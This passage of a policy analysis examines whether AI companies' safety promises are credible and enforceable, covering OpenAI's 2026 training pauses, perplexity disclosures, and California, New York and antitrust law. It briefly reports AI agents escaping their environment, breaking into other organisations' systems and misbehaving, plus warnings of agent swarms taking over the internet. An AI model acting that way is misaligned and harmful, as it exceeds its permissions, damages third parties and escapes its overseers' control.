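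OpenAI also seems to have held back a finished model. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from Moveable Feed, a newsletter relaying other reports, said on 29 September that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its newest model after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The model was apparently GPT-6.1 Astra, since the next release after GPT-6 was GPT-6.2. Withholding a model that is ready to sell is usually a bigger sacrifice than delaying an experiment, but a better model followed within about two months, so OpenAI lost at most two months of extra sales.

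### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figures for either the standards or the pause.

The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, just under 4% of a year, so OpenAI lost at most 4% of a year's research, and only if everything else had stopped too. If the paused runs used a quarter of its research computing, the loss was about 1%. The second pause was over within about eight weeks, and probably much sooner, because OpenAI still had to finish and test GPT-6.2 before releasing it. If that pause lasted three weeks and stopped half of the research, OpenAI lost another 3%. A reasonable guess for the two pauses together is a few per cent of a year's research.

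That may understate the commercial damage. OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September and GPT-6.2 in November, so a two-week delay is perhaps a quarter of the time between releases, and customers can change supplier during the delay.

On the other hand, OpenAI had another use for at least some of the idle chips. In September so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, just as the Soviet Union lost less by giving up tanks it could no longer afford.

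The monitoring may eventually burden OpenAI more than the pauses. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. That is several times most estimates for Anthropic's classifiers in 2025, although OpenAI's figure applies only to work inside the company. The burden lasts as long as the monitors run, but OpenAI could later reduce the monitoring without outsiders noticing.

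### Caution, necessity or publicity

OpenAI may have had little choice about the first pause. Continuing to run models in an environment they could escape from would have risked another break-in, and politicians were already reacting to the first break-in. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported in August that American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company that cared only about profit might well have stopped for two weeks to repair its systems.

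Publicity explains some of the timing. OpenAI presented the August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", although much of that pause was spent on repairs. The agent escaped on September 20, but OpenAI didn't announce the second pause until September 25, just after an embarrassing disclosure about government websites. If the escape alone had made a pause necessary, OpenAI could have called one days earlier, though it may have needed that time to find out what had happened.

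Other things OpenAI did are harder to explain either way. It kept its largest training run on hold after the two weeks ended. It also admitted that its staff had failed to follow their emergency procedure, and that by mid-September it had found about two dozen cases of agents misbehaving. According to 罗, it notified dozens of outside organisations about improper activity. Some of this would probably have come out anyway, but a company interested only in its image would have been slower to reveal it.

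An insincere company would also have paused, but it would have called the evidence about Astra inconclusive and restarted every training run, including the largest, once the repairs were done. It would not have spent a fifth more on computing to monitor its own models.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sincere company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and an insincere one 70% of the time. A rival that began with even odds would be 58% confident that OpenAI was sincere after seeing it pause, which is still below the two thirds it needs in the assurance game. If a sincere company would also keep its largest run on hold 60% of the time and an insincere one 20%, seeing OpenAI do so would raise the rival's confidence to 80%. But the rival would have to verify that the run was really on hold, and in August it had only OpenAI's word.

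The most likely explanation is that the incidents forced OpenAI to stop and that it was then somewhat more careful than it had to be. A rival could conclude that OpenAI will accept weeks of delay when its own safeguards fail. The pauses are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop because the race was going too fast, since neither was a response to that.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September, between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for a broader slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. He did not ask them to stop, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer.

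Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside the companies. Second, American frontier companies would agree on limits to what their models can do, with mandatory checks at each limit. They might also discuss limits on training compute and on how fast AI speeds up AI research. Third, other countries would adopt the same system. Amodei also warned that within 6 to 12 months, swarms of more powerful agents might be able to take over the internet.

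OpenAI was calling for a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared, so Altman was not simply following Anthropic when he endorsed it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), published three days before the essay, described the company's appeals. Siddiqui relays a Bloomberg report that, at a staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

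A promise to slow down is hard to check because it depends on the baseline. If a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, and AI researchers could now raise that to 20, the company could hold itself to 15 and consider that a large slowdown. Outsiders would see it moving faster than the year before.

A joint slowdown would also benefit whoever was ahead. If the leader is three months ahead and every company halves its pace, the next company will need six months to get to where the leader is now. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote the essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself.

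### Who promised what

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both said Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the essay a step in the right direction. The four men had committed themselves to very different things, though news reports often treated these reactions as a rare agreement among rivals.

| | What he said his company would do alone | What depended on others | What was only agreement |
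|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Limits on capabilities, with mandatory checks | |
| Altman | Offer the same access, and not pursue a stock market listing in 2026 | A coordinated pause, and later common limits | That Amodei was right |
| Musk | No promise reported | No promise reported | That Amodei was right |
| Hassabis | No promise reported | No promise reported | That the essay was a step in the right direction |

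Nobody in the first column promised to slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI each offered to give outsiders access, which would help with a slowdown without itself being a slowdown. Musk could agree with Amodei without changing anything at xAI. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, so his approval did not commit Google to anything.

Altman had come closest to a general promise in August, when he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". He did not say what OpenAI would do. Its second pause a month later was at least consistent with his statement.

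He said OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 because it still had a lot of safety work to do. A listing would have raised money for more chips and brought in shareholders who might object to a pause. Postponing it was therefore a real concession if OpenAI was otherwise ready to list, but the company gave up very little if it expected a poor price. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing that autumn.

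President Trump and parts of the industry opposed slowing down, and the White House accord of 29 September did not ask companies to reduce their pace. This opposition made Amodei's plan safer to endorse, because an executive could support mandatory limits without much fear that the government would soon impose them. It also gave sincere companies a good reason to doubt that everyone else would slow down. Still, an executive who publicly disagreed with the president ran some risk of losing his favour, which makes the endorsements slightly more credible than if they had carried no risk.

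### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

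The second principle puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that was unsure about the safeguards would have to hold back, whereas the first scenario in Anthropic's Appendix A lets Anthropic continue when it is unsure about its rivals.

The first principle could undermine the second, depending on how companies measure what people can do. Scientists can do more with a good AI assistant than without one. If that counts as an increase in human ability, each new generation of AI would help justify a higher limit for the next one.

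OpenAI suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. It did not say where that threshold would be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to commit to this. As worded, OpenAI's own commitment does not depend on other companies making the same one. But OpenAI would decide what counts as giving up control, and it said in the same statement that continuing to build smarter AI was imperative.

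OpenAI complained that each company now has to decide how careful to be without knowing what standards its rivals apply, so the cautious ones risk falling behind. It gave its own September pause as an example. The complaint is fair, and it describes the assurance game from a player's point of view. But OpenAI had not told its rivals what standard it applied either, and it could do something about that. When it paused in September, it said it would restart once it was "confident".

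### What perplexity measures

A limit on capability requires a numerical measure, and OpenAI had proposed one a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. As a start, he published OpenAI's own figures for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model from November.

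Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the tokens that really come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

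OpenAI reported the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on its internal source code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Perplexity has some advantages over training compute, the more familiar basis for setting limits. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called it a much better measure because a large part of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap on training at that level would not have affected those models.

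But perplexity reflects only pretraining, and much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Anthropic compared several of OpenAI's models in its reply to Pachocki, and a summary by the Japanese news site oaoage gives the figures. AECI, the index in the last column, measures overall capability.

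| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable of the two.

A cap on perplexity would still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capabilities at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models followed the same pattern, two years of progress would take nearly four under a cap. Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve, and is unsure whether the result transfers. A company at the cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and might get more out of it than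 companies do now.

### The disclosure as a signal

OpenAI cannot take back the figures it published. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and thezvi thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. This is a sunk cost in the sense used in the first section, because OpenAI has incurred it whether or not it ever respects a limit.

An insincere company could also have had reasons to do the same. The figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next model, which would appeal to investors and recruits. OpenAI also chose a measure, perplexity, that leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted, and reinforcement learning had produced most of the company's gains between 2023 and late 2025. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose perplexity for this reason, but a rival would probably consider the possibility.

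The figures are also hard to check. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test that uses OpenAI's private code, and the company admits it had little text that its models had not already seen. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. An embedded evaluator could confirm the numbers for a rival without the code leaving OpenAI.

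A rival in the assurance game wants to know how careful OpenAI will be, but the figures, even if accurate, show only how far it has got. They would help mainly if companies later agreed on a limit, because each would then need to know where the others stood to see whether anyone had crossed it. OpenAI was the first to provide that information. The disclosure is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI wants a common measure, but weak evidence that it would stop at a limit.

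### What rivals did

Anthropic responded within two weeks. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Ajeya Cotra of METR had said that she hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, and thezvi had called on Anthropic to do so. Even so, this is the clearest example of reciprocity in 2026, because Anthropic quickly released the same kind of information as its rival and said that it was doing so in response.

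Outsiders cannot directly compare the two curves, because each company measured its models on its own code. They can compare how fast the companies' losses fell, but they cannot tell which company is ahead.

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but had three objections to basing a limit on it. Loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning. A company could change its score by altering how it trains or tests a model. And a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage. The objections are reasonable, but they mean Anthropic and OpenAI have not agreed on what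 to limit.

Anthropic's curve is also evidence that it had not slowed down much, if at all. It includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than the earlier ones, and 凤凰网 describes it as a marked jump in overall capability over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic's models were improving rapidly ten weeks after Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace, though the company may have held back work that would have sped them up further. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had a reason to display its progress, since it was about to sell shares.

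No other leading company appears to have paused training between July and early December, although Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published loss curves either, but they signed the White House accord, under which companies are to set safety standards and best practices. Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies set them.

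In September Altman had also asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards, and at the end of November Amodei published proposed principles for AI legislation. None of this had produced an agreement to slow down. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have named a limit, on loss or any other measure, that it would not pass until its safeguards caught up.

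## Who can hold a company to its promise

A promise binds a company only if somebody is able and willing to punish the company for breaking it. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it lost some trust, but nobody could fine it or take it to court. Several parties have more power over an AI company than its critics do, but most of them use it to protect charities, consumers or investors, and none has the job of reassuring a competitor.

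### Attorneys general and the FTC

State attorneys general in the US supervise charities and can sue directors who use a charity's assets for the wrong purpose. To enforce OpenAI's assist clause this way, California or Delaware would have to prove that the nonprofit's directors betrayed its mission by letting the company keep competing. Courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and OpenAI's directors could answer that remaining a leading AI developer also serves the mission. California would have a simpler case if OpenAI broke a specific term of its 2025 memorandum with the state.

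No attorney general appears to have publicly asked OpenAI whether it would still step aside for a rival, though several have taken action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. California's Rob Bonta is investigating OpenAI over the break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

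The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. A promise about the future is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it, or went on advertising it after dropping it.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials, and that the FTC plans to make executives testify. The documents and testimony might reveal whether a company advertised a safety promise it did not intend to keep. But if OpenAI broke its promise to help a competitor, the agency would struggle to explain how that harmed people who pay for a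 chatbot.

### Shareholders, boards and trusts

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose, but members of the public cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company, or only $2 million worth of shares if the company is listed on a national exchange. In September 2026, 2% of OpenAI was worth roughly $15 billion, so a stock market listing would let far more people sue.

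They would probably still lose. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A board could say that it kept competing because a careful company does more good as one of the leaders, and many sensible people believe that.

Investors can also sue over misleading statements, but they have to show that they lost money, and a company that breaks a promise to pause may rise in value. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission.

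A controlling nonprofit or trust can replace a company's directors without proving anything in court. OpenAI's nonprofit can dismiss the directors of its business, and Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's board. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive in 2023, but the staff forced it to reinstate him within five days. Disciplining the business would now be awkward for the nonprofit, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the business's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

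### Staff, customers and rivals

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. Under SB 53, a California law discussed below, AI companies may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee is dismissed and shows that the report contributed, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

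This protection covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It would help a tester who reported that the company had trained a model its own framework prohibited. It would do much less for an OpenAI lawyer who learned that the directors had decided never to apply the assist clause, because that decision would not in itself break SB 53.

Employees can also apply pressure by threatening to leave, but few seem to want their companies to stop. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies asked the US government to support tools that would let the world slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

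Customers can cancel their subscriptions, but they mostly pay for capable models and have little reason to punish a company for building them. In September 2026, four customers went to court to complain that AI companies had agreed to slow down.

A rival has the strongest interest in the promise but perhaps the weakest legal claim, because it has no contract with the company that made it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result, but the promise has to be clear. A rival that had slowed down because of the assist clause would have to persuade a judge that "comes close to building AGI" has a definite meaning. It would find it easier to speed up again, which the promise was supposed to prevent.

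### What California's law can punish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer must also "comply with" the framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

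| What the company does | Can California fine it? |
|---|---|
| Keeps training a model after its framework told it to stop | Yes |
| Says it followed the framework when it did not | Yes, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable |
| Uses an escape clause in the framework as written | No |
| Weakens the framework and publishes the new text with a reason within 30 days | No |
| Weakens the framework and publishes no reason | Yes, if the change is "material" |
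| Breaks a promise that appears only in another document, such as a charter | Only if it made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk |

The fine is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a stock market filing that Lévesque cites. That is about $120 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about 12 minutes of revenue. The law doesn't say whether each day of a breach counts separately. If it did, a year-long breach could cost $365 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

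A finding that a company broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine, because journalists, customers and other regulators would notice. The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI thought its own rules were unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the law, and no penalty appears to have followed.

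SB 53 may also not cover some important models. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and an Anthropic co-founder has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Anthropic could argue that the law doesn't require it to follow its framework for those models, even if they are among the most capable in the world.

### Rewriting the promise first

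Suppose a company's framework says it will stop training if a model scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, and a model scores 55. If the company keeps training, California can fine it. If the board first raises the limit to 70, the company can keep training and publish the new limit, with a reason, within 30 days. California might argue that the old limit applies until the company publishes the new one, but the company could avoid that argument by publishing immediately.

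Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 requires companies to adopt a safety plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law gave nobody the power to stop it. Anthropic treated the RSP as voluntary and had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so the promise to pause may never have been enforceable under the law.

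The duty to give a reason offers some protection. If a company said it had raised the limit because the test was unreliable, but its emails showed that it wanted to avoid a pause, California could argue that the explanation was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove without a whistleblower. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so a company may be able to make a series of small changes without explaining any of them.

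Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will stop at a score of 50" takes a legal risk it could avoid by writing "we will respond appropriately" instead.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says that the state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, but private parties cannot sue. That summary does not list a company's failure to follow its own framework as a ground for suing, but SB 53 does.

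New York's final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If its powers extend that far, the office could require companies to give notice before weakening their frameworks, which would close much of the gap in California's law.

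Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits would raise the chance of proving a breach. In the earlier numerical example, raising that chance from 25% to 75% was enough to deter an insincere promise. But if a company rewrites its promise in March, an auditor who checks the company's conduct against the current text in December won't catch anything that only the old text ruled out.

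### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Companies can also be punished under competition law for keeping a promise. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that pauses without agreeing to it with anyone is generally acting lawfully. Companies that only watch and match one another are usually safe too, unless there is further evidence of an agreement.

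Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. The companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978, engineers who had banned competitive bidding argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

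The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies design it. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself and high if they all sign an agreement. Felstead finds separate contracts between each company and the same auditor more defensible, though a court might still see a joint restraint, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

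Under signaling theory, binding commitments, notice to rivals, inspections and penalties would all make a joint pause more believable. But a plaintiff in an antitrust case would use the same features as evidence that the companies had an illegal agreement.

The four customers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September relied on public statements. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay on slowing down as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk.

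The complaint looks weak, because companies can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to do it, and Anthropic's models kept improving rapidly that autumn. But the customers are asking for triple damages. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that a joint slowdown cost them a tenth of that for six months. They would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million. A company could pay far more for keeping a joint promise than the $1 million California can charge for a single violation.

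### Helping a competitor

OpenAI promised both to stop competing with another company and to assist it, and the second promise creates a legal risk that the first does not. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could probably have stopped competing on its own. But assisting the other company requires that company's consent, so a court could treat the whole arrangement as an agreement to reduce output.

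OpenAI could lower its antitrust risk by deciding on its own to stop competing, without negotiating with the leading company, and publishing its safety research for anyone to use. A joint research project might also be possible. Under a federal statute, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so OpenAI would need to show that its decision to stop was not part of the research agreement.

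OpenAI said in 2019 that it would accept a merger, but that would be harder still. American law prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and the authorities review large ones before they close. They would have an obvious reason to object to a merger between two of the leading AI companies.

### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei asked for a waiver, but Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News. They may have been talking about different things, since comparing safety tests carries much less legal risk for two companies than agreeing to delay their products.

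Officials have mostly been hostile to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. The administration thinks the companies want protection from competition, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Justice Department's antitrust chief had sounded more flexible in April. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that he was open to "creative solutions" but said his team still had to crack down on unlawful collaborations.

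*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, the customers said in their lawsuit that Congress had not enacted any exemption.

Lawyers disagree, though few want a broad antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects answers from unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.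 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results or report incidents to one another. It would be much less useful for a joint pause, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead proposes a law that requires developers to stop at set thresholds, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, but he doubts Congress will pass one soon.

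### Raising the price of a breach

Without a new law, companies could still make their promises harder to break.

If a company makes its promise in a contract with a named rival, the rival could sue to enforce any definite terms. This works for promises to share safety information or admit inspectors, but a contract to stop competing is the kind antitrust law is most likely to condemn.

An independent panel, rather than OpenAI itself, could decide whether a rival has met the conditions of OpenAI's assist clause. OpenAI and Microsoft have already agreed to let such a panel decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

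**Notice periods.** A company could promise to give two years' notice before weakening its commitment. Such a requirement would have made Anthropic's promise to pause much harder to escape.

Inspectors could look for large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, by comparing a company's computing records with its electricity use and asking about any gap. They would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need access to the company's internal records and staff, and they could still miss an undisclosed data centre.

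**Forfeitable bonds.** A company could hand over a sum of money, or bond, that it loses if it breaks its promise. In the earlier example, a pause costs 45, while breaking the promise carries a 75% chance of losing 50, or 37.5 on average. If the company also loses a bond of 20 when a breach is proven, the average loss rises to 52.5, so pausing costs the company less. Any bond above 10 would be enough. An honest company gets its bond back, so it gives up only what it could have earned with the money in the meantime.

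Patell and Guest object to most penalties because a fixed sum may look trivial to a company that is close to building AGI. A bond made of the company's own shares would avoid some of this problem, because the shares become more valuable as the expected gains from AGI grow. If a breach has a 75% chance of being proven, a bond of 5% of the company gives breaking the promise an expected cost of 3.75% of the company's value. That could enforce a six-month halt that costs 3%, but a permanent stop that halves the company's value would take a bond of two thirds of the company.

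### A stop-and-assist promise with a bond

OpenAI could therefore start with a smaller promise than the one in its charter:

> Every January and July, an independent panel will test OpenAI's best model, released or not, and other developers' best released models on computer tasks that are new to all of them. If another developer's model completes at least 70% of the tasks and beats OpenAI's by 20 percentage points in two tests in a row, and that developer gives independent evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI will stop training new models for six months. During that time, OpenAI will publish its safety research and tools for any developer to use. A trustee holds new shares equal to 5% of OpenAI. If the panel finds that OpenAI has broken this promise, the trustee will give the shares to charities unconnected with OpenAI. OpenAI must announce any weakening of this promise at least two years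 before it takes effect.

The trigger is now two test results in a row instead of a forecast about AGI. Requiring two keeps OpenAI from having to stop every time the lead changes. Whether a company is "safety-conscious" now depends on whether it admits evaluators, which can be checked, though it could still ignore their advice.

A three-member panel could judge whether OpenAI is keeping its promise. OpenAI's nonprofit could choose one member, California's attorney general another, and those two members the third. No member should own shares in an AI company. The panel would need inspectors inside OpenAI to test its unreleased models and check that training had stopped.

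At OpenAI's September 2026 valuation, the penalty would be nearly $40 billion. The shares would go to charities because a rival that stood to receive them would have a reason to allege a breach. OpenAI would sign nothing with a competitor, which makes the promise easier to defend under antitrust law. The antitrust risk would grow if competitors adopted the same text, since a plaintiff could describe that as offer and acceptance. American courts refuse to enforce contract penalties that are far larger than the harm, so OpenAI would have to give the shares to the trustee at the start and get them back only if it kept its promise.

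The new promise is weaker than the charter in two ways. OpenAI would stop for six months instead of stepping aside, and the leader would get published research instead of researchers and computers. A rival that keeps its best model secret would also never trigger the promise.

The largest remaining loophole is that the promise binds OpenAI but not its employees. During a halt, its researchers could move to Microsoft or another competitor and continue their work there, as nearly all of them threatened to do in 2023. OpenAI could not prevent this by contract, because California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.
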